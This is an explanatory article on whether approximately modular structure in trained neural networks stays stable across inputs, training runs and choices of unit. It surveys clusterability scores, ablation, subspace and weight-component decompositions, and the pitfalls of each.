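# Stability of approximate modular structure in neural networks across contexts

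## What a module is in a neural network, and what stability would mean

A module in a neural network is a part that does an identifiable job and depends little on the other parts. Engineers rarely build modules in. They train the whole network at once, and any modules that appear are a by-product, so researchers have to look for them afterwards. Researchers then check whether the division they found is stable, meaning that it still holds when, for example, the inputs or the training run change.

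A neuron, or unit, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer after the first takes the previous layer's activations as input. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixels and the last gives a score to each possible label. Training runs many examples through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still vary with the input. A division of the network can therefore change from one input to the next if it depends on activations, but not if it depends only on the weights.

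The basic experiment for testing what part of a network does is ablation. The experimenter replaces the part's activations with zero, their average over many inputs, or their values on another input, then runs the rest of the network and records what it can no longer do. If the network stops recognising cars but still recognises dogs, the part is presumably involved in recognising cars. This inference is uncertain because another part may do the same job and hide the loss, and the replacement values may disrupt the remaining layers in ways unrelated to the missing information.

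### Near-decomposability

The best-known account of a whole made of weakly interacting parts comes from a 1962 essay by Herbert Simon, an economist and early artificial intelligence researcher. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days, the temperature is uniform throughout the building.

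The rate $r_{ij}$ at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of difference is large for neighbours in the same room, small across a wall between rooms, and zero where two cubicles have no common wall. With the cubicles listed room by room, the large coefficients all fall in square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every coefficient outside the blocks is below some small number $\varepsilon$. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, when one temperature per room is enough to describe the building.

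Near-decomposability comes in degrees, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ admits fewer systems. A neural network is approximately separable if its parts interact by less than a stated bound on a stated measure. The word "separable" has no definite meaning unless both are specified.

A cut divides a network into parts that an inspector then treats as separate. Cuts are useful for inspecting a large model because nobody can take in billions of weights at once, so the examination has to go piece by piece. This works only if what the inspector learns about one piece stays true while the other pieces are running. Simon illustrates how much this reduces the work with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. A blind search takes some fifty billion billion tries on average, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, the searcher can set the dials one at a time and needs only about five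 hundred. The Berkeley thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* makes the same point about reading a network as a program with several steps, whose parts must work independently enough for someone to understand them in isolation. If a cut only looks clean, the inspector may approve a part whose behaviour depends on something in a piece nobody has examined.

### Three senses of "separate"

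In Simon's building, a single matrix fully describes how separate the rooms are. Its coefficients show which rooms touch and determine how much one room warms when another is heated. A neural network has no such matrix, and researchers have used "module" in at least three senses.

Two parts of a network can count as separate modules if the connections between them are few or weak. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) use this sense in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treat every neuron as a node in a graph, take the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the link, and look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. For each group, they calculate the share of its connection weight that leaves the group, and they add these shares to get a score called the n-cut. The score doesn't use the data or the activations.

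Modules can also be defined as parts whose activations carry little information about each other. This definition depends on the inputs as well as the weights, because the activations of two unconnected parts will be correlated if both respond to the same feature of an image. Conditional mutual information is therefore often more useful, since it measures the dependence that remains when a third variable is known.

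Finally, the parts may have separate effects on behaviour, so that when one is removed the network loses one ability and keeps the rest. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argued for this sense. They froze a trained network and trained an on-off mask over its individual weights to keep only those needed for a chosen subtask. In one experiment, a recurrent network (one that feeds its activations back into itself over several time steps) had to add two separate pairs of numbers. When they deleted the weights needed for the first sum, the network's accuracy fell to 2 per cent on that sum and stayed at 100 per cent on the other.

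A single cut through a network can produce modules in one of the three senses but not in another. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained a network made of two groups of 100 neurons, with dense connections inside each group and a variable number between them. Each group receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. In the ideal division of labour, each group classifies its own digit and passes the other group a single bit, odd or even.

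How separate the groups are in that ideal solution depends on the sense used. In the first sense, the cut is almost perfect, because the message needs only one connection in each direction, out of 10,000 possible. The groups are less separate statistically. If the digits are independent and each group holds only its own digit (about 3.3 bits) and the other's parity (1 bit), the groups share both parities, which is 2 of the 4.3 bits that each one holds, or nearly half. Their effects also overlap, since ablating the first group removes both its digit and the bit that decides which digit to report, causing errors even where the right answer was the second group's digit. The effects would have looked separate if the experimenter had tested only whether the second group can still classify its own digit, so the behaviour being tested needs to be specified as much as $\varepsilon$ does.

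Trained networks mostly did not find the ideal solution. Béna and Goodman measured structure with Q, a standard score that compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. For two equal groups, Q runs from 0 to 0.5. At a Q of 0.35 they found little or no specialization of either group on its own digit. On two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only above 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections remain in each direction. A later version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), used groups of 25 neurons and added an ablation measure; specialization was still weak at a Q above 0.4. The lack of specialization at 0.35 is perhaps less surprising than it sounds, because by their own formula that score leaves about 18 per cent of the cross-connections in place, some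 1,800 each way, to carry a message of one bit. These are also toy networks, and Béna and Goodman allow that Q may not be the best measure of structure. But the experiments are enough to show that we can't infer directly from few connections between groups that the groups have separate effects.

Two parts may also have many connections but little effect on each other, because the connections' contributions cancel or the connections stay idle on the inputs of interest. Csordás and colleagues add that two computations can run through the same neurons but use different weights, in which case the neurons do little more than pass signals along.

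### How the question entered interpretability

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, took up these questions in earnest between March 2020 and October 2021. Others had already sorted neurons into groups, but Filan and colleagues point out that this earlier work had not shown that trained networks were more modular than untrained ones, or than networks with the same weights in shuffled order. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, compared each trained network with 320 shuffled versions of itself. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) was more clusterable, meaning it had a lower n-cut, than all its shuffled versions. The same was true of two thirds of the networks trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small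 colour photographs. Half of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all their shuffled versions.

Csordás and colleagues objected that same year that groups drawn from connectivity or activation statistics might not correspond to functions. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by ablating each cluster and comparing the effect with that of ablating 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. More clusters were important to performance than chance would predict, but clusters did not always matter more on average than the random groups. This suggests that the method finds some real parts along with others that are no better than a random selection. Nearly all of this work concerned image classifiers.

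### What may be stable, and in which contexts

A module can be stable in its membership (which units belong to it), its function (what it does), or its score on some measure of separation, and it can be stable in one of these without being stable in the others.

Modules in different networks can have the same function even when there is no obvious way to tell whether they have the same members. The first two layers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, are split into two branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. During training, detectors of black-and-white edges gathered in one branch and colour detectors in the other. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same division appears in retrained versions of AlexNet, in other architectures whose early layers are split the same way, and when the training images are scenes from a different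 collection. It also reports that in another network, InceptionV1, one branch with 96 of a layer's 480 neurons held all 30 of the layer's curve-related features, though that branch also uses larger filters than its neighbours, which may account for part of the effect. *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov) reports similar groupings in later layers of the same network.

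In one of Filan and colleagues' tests, ten networks trained separately on handwritten digits had n-cuts that averaged 1.840 with a standard deviation of 0.015, less than 1 per cent of the mean. The score was stable across the networks, but it does not measure whether the clusters in one network correspond to those in another.

A module's function can change even when its member neurons and the modularity score stay the same. In their 2025 experiments, Béna and Goodman switched the two digits on at different times. While only one digit was visible, the group meant for the other digit also began to specialize on the visible one. Once both digits were on, each group specialized on its own digit, and this specialization then declined as the groups continued to communicate. The neurons in each group and the connections between them were the same throughout.

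A context is whatever may vary while the cut is supposed to hold. What one can check, and how directly, differs from one context to the next:

| What varies | Membership | Function | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual input | Fixed for a cut based on weights; may change for one based on activations | Ablate the part on each input in turn | Fixed if it uses weights alone |
| The sample used to find the parts | Find the parts again and compare the lists | Ablate the old and new parts on the same inputs | Recompute for the new parts |
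| The input distribution | Find the parts again on inputs of the new kind | Ablate the old parts on the new inputs | Recompute; dependence can rise although no weight has changed |
| Fine-tuning (further training, often on a narrower task) | Compare the lists directly, since each neuron keeps its place | Ablate before and after | Recompute |
| The training run | Match up the neurons of the two networks first | Compare what ablation costs in each network | Compare directly if the networks have the same shape |

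Comparing separate training runs requires the matching step because swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Two runs could therefore reach the same solution with their neurons in a different order, and a comparison by position would find nothing in common.

### The Jaccard index

Once two lists of units refer to the same positions, the usual measure of their agreement is the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union:

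$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index $J$ is zero when the sets have no member in common and one when they are identical. In between, it is lower than the overlap most readers would picture. If two parts of 100 neurons each have 72 in common, they contain 128 different neurons in total, so $J$ is 72/128, or 0.56. Two sets of equal size share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members, so an index of 0.8 means that about 89 per cent are shared.

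Some overlap arises by chance. Two random sets of 100 neurons from a layer of 1,000 will share about 10 of the roughly 190 distinct neurons they contain, which gives an index of 0.05. For random sets that each hold a fraction $f$ of the units, the expected index is close to $f/(2-f)$, or about $f/2$ when $f$ is small. An index of 0.4 is therefore about eighty times the chance level for parts that each hold 1 per cent of the units, but only slightly above the chance level of 0.33 for parts that each hold half of them.

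Unequal sizes lower the index as well. When Csordás and colleagues trained one network to add and multiply, multiplication needed about 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Two sets with that size ratio cannot score above 0.26, even if the larger contains the smaller. The team therefore also divides the overlap by the size of the smaller set, which gives one whenever one set contains the other.

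## Choosing neurons, subspaces or weight components as the parts

The Jaccard index compares two lists of members, so researchers must first choose what kind of member to list. Most of the studies described so far listed neurons, which are convenient because the architecture already contains them. But ordinary training doesn't force a network to keep each job in its own set of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found networks that fail a test for modules when the parts are groups of neurons but pass it when the parts are subspaces, meaning groups of directions in activation space.

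### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

A layer with $D$ neurons produces a vector $\mathbf{h}(x)$ of $D$ activations for each input $x$. Saha and colleagues multiply this vector by a $D \times D$ matrix $Q$ and cut the result into three blocks:

$$Q\,\mathbf{h}(x) = [\,\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first block is meant for function A, the second for function B, and the remainder for everything else the layer represents. $Q$ is always invertible, so the experimenter can recover the original activations.

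$Q$ comes from one of three families. A permutation reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. An orthogonal matrix rotates the space and keeps all lengths and angles. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space, up to a limit on its condition number (the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest). Each family contains the previous one, so two functions that are separable by neurons are also separable by a rotation and by a linear map, but the reverse does not hold.

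Suppose a network has two neurons, and task A depends on a quantity $a$ and task B on a quantity $b$. If one neuron's activation is $a$ and the other's is $b$, each neuron is a module. If the activations are $a+b$ and $a-b$, both neurons take part in both tasks, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis that depends only on $a$ and another that depends only on $b$. If the activations are $a$ and $a+b$, no rotation separates the two quantities. Changing $a$ moves the activations along $(1,1)$ and changing $b$ moves them along $(0,1)$. These directions are 45 degrees apart, and a rotation can't make them perpendicular. A more general linear map can still separate the quantities, because subtracting the first activation from the second gives $b$.

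The larger families also have far more free parameters. For a layer of 256 neurons, a rotation has 32,640 angles and a general matrix has 65,536 entries.

### Fitting the map and scoring the split

For recurrent networks trained on explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues attach a linear readout to each block. They train $Q$ and the readouts together until block A alone is enough to solve task A and block B alone is enough to solve task B. This objective doesn't require block A to be useless for task B, so they test that afterwards by ablation. At every time step they apply $Q$, set one block to zero, apply the inverse of $Q$, and let the network continue from the altered activations.

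They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\!\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\ 0\big)$$

The selective drop $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the accuracy a task loses when the experimenter ablates its own block, and the collateral drop $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the accuracy it loses when the experimenter ablates the other task's block. The index is above zero only if the smaller of the two selective drops is larger than the larger of the two collateral drops.

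One of their experiments gives all the numbers needed for an example. Ten networks of 256 neurons saw noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a cue told them which one to report. The averages were:

| Condition | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block ablated | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block ablated | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder ablated | 72.4% | 72.0% |

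The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6. These four drops form a small damage matrix, a table of how much each ablation lowers accuracy on each task. The index calculated from these averages is the smaller intended drop minus the larger side effect, 0.314 minus 0.036, or about 0.28. The scale nominally runs to 1, but a network that guesses between two answers is still right half the time. If ablation reduces the network to guessing, the index can't exceed about 0.37, so these networks reached roughly three quarters of the possible value. Ablating the remainder lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks. The networks are therefore better described as two fairly separate blocks that rely on shared machinery than as two modules side by side.

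Pretrained vision and language models have no pair of tasks to read out, so the team trained $Q$ on comparisons. They compared each picture with one of the same scene in a different artistic style and one of a different scene in the same style. Training pulled the same-scene pair together in the content block and the same-style pair together in the style block. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammatical template but different words.

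### How the verdict changes with the units

The main comparison uses recurrent networks that had each learned eleven tasks borrowed from neuroscience. Two of these tasks share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus activation function, which stays near zero for strongly negative inputs, and others used tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. The double dissociation index for this pair of tasks was:

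| Parts | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Neurons, assigned by a trained permutation | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of neurons were specialized, meaning that their activity had at least three times as much variance in one task as in the other, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. The two tasks are separable in the tanh networks too, but looking at neurons alone would lead someone to call only the softplus networks modular.

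The difference between 0.00 and 0.47 is too large to be due to chance. Saha and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 held-out trials per task, so the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 0.02. The 0.47 is the best result across all the block sizes and condition-number limits they tried, which favours the linear map, but choosing the best setting should add only a few hundredths.

The increase from 0.37 to 0.47 is less reliable. The linear map starts from the trained rotation, and the procedure keeps whichever version does best on a proxy for the index, which favours the more flexible map. Training also doesn't always find the best linear map. In the softplus networks the rotation scored slightly higher than the linear map, even though every rotation is a linear map. The motion and colour networks are better evidence that a linear map can be necessary, because neurons and rotations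 scored near zero there at every block size from 2 to 50.

These networks also show that a network doesn't necessarily use a subspace that contains information. Linear regression found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence well ($R^2$ of 0.77) and another that did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

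For this reason the vision and language results are weaker evidence than the recurrent ones. They rest on retrieval. For a given picture, the team found its nearest neighbours within each block and counted how many had the same scene or style. In Swin-Base, an image classifier, when the blocks were sets of neurons, searching the style block returned pictures of the right style 1.1 times as often as searching the content block. The ratio rose to 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. For scenes, the corresponding ratios were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Language models showed the same ordering for grammar and meaning in most comparisons. In ResNets, another family of image classifiers, style remained hard to separate with any of the maps.

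The retrieval results show that $Q$ can sort the information into different blocks, but not that the classifier would still recognise objects if someone removed the style block. The paper's abstract describes content and style as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but its discussion acknowledges that the vision and language evaluations used retrieval and proposes the ablation as future work.

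Another problem with subspaces is that they describe where information sits at one point in the network, and the next nonlinearity can mix what the rotation separated. A neuron that receives $a+b$ outputs $\tanh(a+b)$, which can't be written as a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$. Csordás and colleagues also pointed out that two computations can pass through the same neurons using different weights. Some researchers therefore divide up the weights instead.

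### Components of the weights

In parameter decomposition, all the weights of a network are treated as one long vector and written as a sum of vectors called parameter components. Since a vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, two further criteria are meant to pick out a split that corresponds to how the network works. The network should need only a few components on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

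The version described by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, begins with each weight matrix separately:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, called a subcomponent, that responds to one direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ in the incoming activations and writes along one direction $\mathbf{u}_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, because a layer may carry out more computations than it has neurons.

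A second set of small networks then estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent on each input. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent is needed to keep the output the same, and 0 means that it can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To make the estimates fit these definitions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, runs the network with the altered weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. It also penalises high importances, so that training marks as many subcomponents as possible as removable. After training, researchers can group subcomponents that tend to be important on the same inputs into larger components.

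Random masks matter because two subcomponents may cancel each other, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. A method that only ever removed all the unimportant subcomponents together would mark both as unimportant. With random masks, one will often be present while the other is mostly absent, which changes the output.

An earlier method stored every component as a full-sized copy of the network's weights and required the user to say in advance how many components would be active. The 2025 method avoids both problems. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, including in cases too difficult for the earlier method.

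*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a language model. Its main change was to add a search for the most damaging combination of subcomponents to remove, which random masks seldom find. The search adjusts the masks step by step to make the output as wrong as possible while leaving the important subcomponents in place. Training then reduces the damage that this search can do. The new method also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because a single rank-one matrix can otherwise end up performing several unrelated functions.

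The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The team divided 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of those still in use (2.1 per cent) were important at each position in a text. Many have a recognisable role, such as responding to opening brackets or to forms of the verb "to be".

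How well the subcomponents reproduce the original model depends on what happens to the unimportant ones. The original model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the subcomponents present, 2.84 when random masks weaken the unimportant ones, and 2.94 when only those with an importance above zero remain. These differences are larger than they look, because the original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training.

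An adversary does much more harm. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, for searches of different lengths:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that complete robustness would be the wrong target, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many idle parts. They don't know how much robustness is enough. In terms of near-decomposability, the bound $\varepsilon$ on how much the parts interact depends on how hard one looks for the worst case, so a claim that the parts are separate should include both the bound and the search used to find it.

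In one of their case studies, the model has to predict a closing angle bracket after a short mathematical expression. A set of 14 subcomponents is enough to make the prediction when all the others are masked according to their estimated importance. The same 14 fail completely under adversarial masks, so an account based on them alone would be seriously incomplete.

The results also count against using attention heads as the parts. Attention heads are the units of a language model that move information between positions in the text, and interpretability researchers often study them one at a time. Most of the subcomponents that control where the model attends have weight in several heads. In one layer, a single pair of subcomponents accounted for much of the attention to recent words across several heads, so treating each head as a separate part would have split this mechanism.

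### The number of parts

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, treat the number of modules, $K$, as a setting and try 5, 10, 15 and 20. They study three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They sort neurons and text samples into modules at the same time, assigning each neuron and each sample to exactly one module. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score, does the same for the samples, and repeats until no move raises the score.

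The score is the product of two quantities. Activation modularity is the average activation, after standardising each neuron, over all the pairs of neuron and sample that fall in the same module. The balance score is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where size is the number of neurons times the number of samples, and it is highest when all modules are equally large. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model the results were:

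| $K$ | Activation modularity | Balance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.465 | 67.5 | 31.4 |
| 10 | 0.711 | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| 15 | 0.892 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 1.048 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

At each $K$ the method beats the other clustering algorithms that Yu and colleagues compare it with, but we can't use the scores to determine which $K$ is right. If all modules are equal, each holds $1/K$ of the neurons and $1/K$ of the samples, so the balance score falls as $1/K^2$. The values in the table follow that rule to within 1 per cent. Activation modularity tends to rise with $K$ because smaller blocks are easier to fill with high values, even in a table of random numbers.

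Whether the finer modules nest inside the coarser ones, as Simon's cubicles nest inside rooms, matters more for stability. If they do, the choice of $K$ sets the level of detail, and what an inspector learns about a module at $K=5$ remains relevant at $K=20$. Otherwise, the two partitions are competing descriptions of the network. One can check for nesting by finding, for each fine module, the largest share of its neurons that falls in a single coarse module. This share is 1 for perfect nesting and about 0.2 for unrelated partitions into large, equal modules when there are five coarse ones.

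Yu and colleagues describe their modules as showing a hierarchy of functions. A hierarchy of topics wouldn't establish that the neurons nest, and nothing in their algorithm makes them nest. The algorithm also favors modules of equal size, which sometimes rules nesting out. For example, fifteen equal modules cannot nest inside ten, because there are three fine modules for every two coarse ones. At best, two of those three each fit inside a coarse module and the third is split evenly between the two, so on average at most 83% of a fine module's neurons fall in one coarse module. A failure to nest between $K=10$ and $K=15$ would therefore be little evidence about the network.

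Other methods guarantee nesting, so finding it is just as uninformative. To group subcomponents into components, Bushnaq and colleagues start with every subcomponent on its own and repeatedly merge two groups, so the groups at any stage nest inside those at every later stage. They continue until one group is left, then use the groups from the stage at which further merging stopped shortening the description of which components are active and what they contain. A setting called $\alpha$ determines how much weight the description of the components' contents gets. By their formula, with 10,000 groups, two equally common subcomponents that are important together half the time should merge only if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. If they are important together 90 per cent of the time, the limit is about 60. The team did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and mostly analysed the subcomponents without grouping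 them.

The number of subcomponents seems less arbitrary, because it doesn't simply grow with the available capacity, though it still depends on the strength of the penalties. When the team repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original capacity, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were in use each time, by a somewhat stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. By contrast, transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a layer with sparsely active units, used almost all the units they had.

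The number of parts can stay stable even when the parts themselves change. The team also measured how often a larger decomposition split the parts of a smaller one. They counted a part as split if it had more than one close match in the larger decomposition, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 as the threshold for a match. By this measure, 2.7 per cent of subcomponents were split, compared with 57 per cent of the units in one type of transcoder. But a subcomponent with no close match also counts as unsplit, and the best matches between decompositions trained from different random starts had an average similarity of only 0.48. The 2.7 per cent figure may therefore partly reflect subcomponents that had no counterpart.

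### When fitting the cut creates the separation

A more flexible map makes separation easier to find, including where there is none. The clearest case is a layer with at least as many neurons as there are examples. Let $H$ be the table of activations, with one row for each of $N$ examples and one column for each of $D$ neurons. If $D \ge N$ and no row is a combination of the others, then the equation

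$$H\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{y}$$

has a solution $\mathbf{w}$ for any list of labels $\mathbf{y}$ whatsoever.

Suppose an experimenter has 200 inputs to a layer of 256 neurons and labels each input for two tasks, A and B, by tossing a coin for each task. Solving the equation once for each set of labels gives two directions, $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$. The experimenter makes these the first two rows of $Q$ and chooses the other rows so that $Q$ has an inverse. On the 200 inputs, the first coordinate gives every A label exactly and the second gives every B label, even though the labels are random. On a new input, each coordinate is right about half the time.

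A rotation can do the same. There are at least 56 directions in which none of the 200 inputs has any activity, and tilting $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$ into these directions makes them perpendicular without changing their values on the sample. A permutation with one neuron per block can't match the coin tosses unless some neuron already happens to. But a block of 200 neurons with its own fitted readout can match them, so large blocks are risky even when the parts are plain neurons.

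Weight components have a similar problem. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with one component for each training example, built to give the right output on that example and marked as unimportant on all others. This decomposition reproduces the training data perfectly but is only a lookup table. It is excluded if any combination of unimportant components must be able to be present without changing the output, because the components made for other examples would interfere.

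Unlike retrieval, ablation also offers some protection against directions that match the labels by coincidence. The experimenter fits the readouts together with $Q$, but not the network's own output weights, so removing such a direction will usually have little effect on the network's answers.

Three controls help to tell a real separation from a fitted one. Held-out data show whether the cut works beyond the sample used to find it. Shuffled labels show how much separation the method produces when the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. Untrained networks show how much of the separation was already in the inputs, since a layer with random weights may well keep the colours of a painting apart from its layout. Saha and colleagues ran the first two of these, along with two others:

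| Control | Recurrent networks | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 500 new trials per task | 100 new scenes in 100 new styles | Sentences from a different dataset |
| Shuffled labels | Index of 0.010, against 0.261 with true labels | Ratios close to 1 | None reported |
| Random maps with the same amount of stretching | Index of 0.0009 | None reported | None reported |
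| Functions that overlap | Index of 0.052 at most | No separation | None reported |
| Untrained network | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The held-out test was essential for the vision models because the 640,000 training pictures showed only 800 scenes in 800 styles, while Swin-Base represents each picture with 1,024 numbers. The method can also show that two functions do not separate well. When two tasks shared most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, even the most favourable linear map hardly separated them.

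Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated their decomposition on held-out text. Their method has no direct counterpart to shuffled labels, because it uses no labels and is designed to match the model's own output.

The missing control, an untrained network, matters most for the vision and language results. An untrained recurrent network can't do the tasks, so it has no accuracy to lose, and a fair comparison would first have to train its output weights. The comparison is simple for images, because one can run the same retrieval test on a Swin-Base with random weights. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the 16-fold preference for style comes from what the classifier learned and how much was already in the images.

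## Measuring separation in the connection weights

A cut based only on the weights uses no labels or inputs, so it can't match random labels by coincidence. But the search for such a cut can still find one that looks good in a random network, so the search needs its own control.

### From a network to a score

Filan and colleagues build a graph from the absolute values of a network's weights. Its nodes include the input pixels and the output scores, and its edges join only neurons in neighbouring layers. They leave out biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels, each made up of all the neurons that detect one pattern at different positions. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the filter that links them.

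A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a part, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of its nodes' degrees. If $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the weight of the edges that leave part $X_i$, then for $k$ parts:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Without the division by volume, the lowest score would often go to a cut that splits off a single neuron.

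Each term is also the probability that a random walk starting inside a part leaves it on the next step. The starting node is picked in proportion to its degree, and each edge is followed with a probability proportional to its weight. The n-cut adds up these probabilities, so it lies between 0 and $k$, and dividing it by $k$ gives the average chance of leaving. Randomly dividing a dense graph into $k$ equal parts gives a score of about $k-1$. A score of 8 is therefore fairly low for 12 parts and impossible for 4.

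Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, includes a factor of one half in her definition but drops it when she derives the random-walk interpretation. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* notes that its scores differ from the standard definition by a factor of two. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) uses "normalized cut" for the share of each part's weight that stays inside it, summed over the parts. This sum equals $k$ minus the n-cut, so a high value means the parts are separate.

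### How spectral clustering proposes a partition

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix $A$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the normalised Laplacian $L = I - D^{-1}A$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron.
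3. Use a neuron's $k$ numbers as its coordinates in a $k$-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.

If the graph consists of $k$ pieces with no edges between them, all the neurons in a piece are mapped to the same point. Weak edges between the pieces spread the points out a little, but k-means can still separate the groups.

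In a chain of four units joined by weights of 4, 2 and 4, the degrees are 4, 6, 6 and 4. The first eigenvector gives every unit the same number, and the second gives them 3, 2, −2 and −3, so k-means with two centres cuts the chain in the middle. The cut crosses a weight of 2 and each half has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4.

Solving the easier problem doesn't always give a good answer to the original one. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing. A close relative of this algorithm cuts them lengthwise when it should cut across, and its result gets worse compared with the best cut as the ladder gets larger. A network's published n-cut is therefore the score of the partition the algorithm found, and a better partition may exist. K-means also depends on its random starting centres. Filan's team found the clustering less stable on large image classifiers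 and raised the number of starts from 10 to 100.

### Rescaling a neuron changes the score

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values as they are. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the function the network computes.

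The n-cut, however, can change a great deal. In the chain, multiplying the second unit's incoming weight by 1/4 and its outgoing weight by 4 makes the weights 1, 8 and 4. The middle cut then scores 8/10 + 8/16 = 1.3. Spectral clustering also proposes a different partition, which splits off the first unit and scores 1.04.

Rescaling can also make a cut look almost perfect. Multiplying the second unit's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 brings the middle cut down to 0.0025. Yet everything the last two units receive from the first two still passes through the cut connection.

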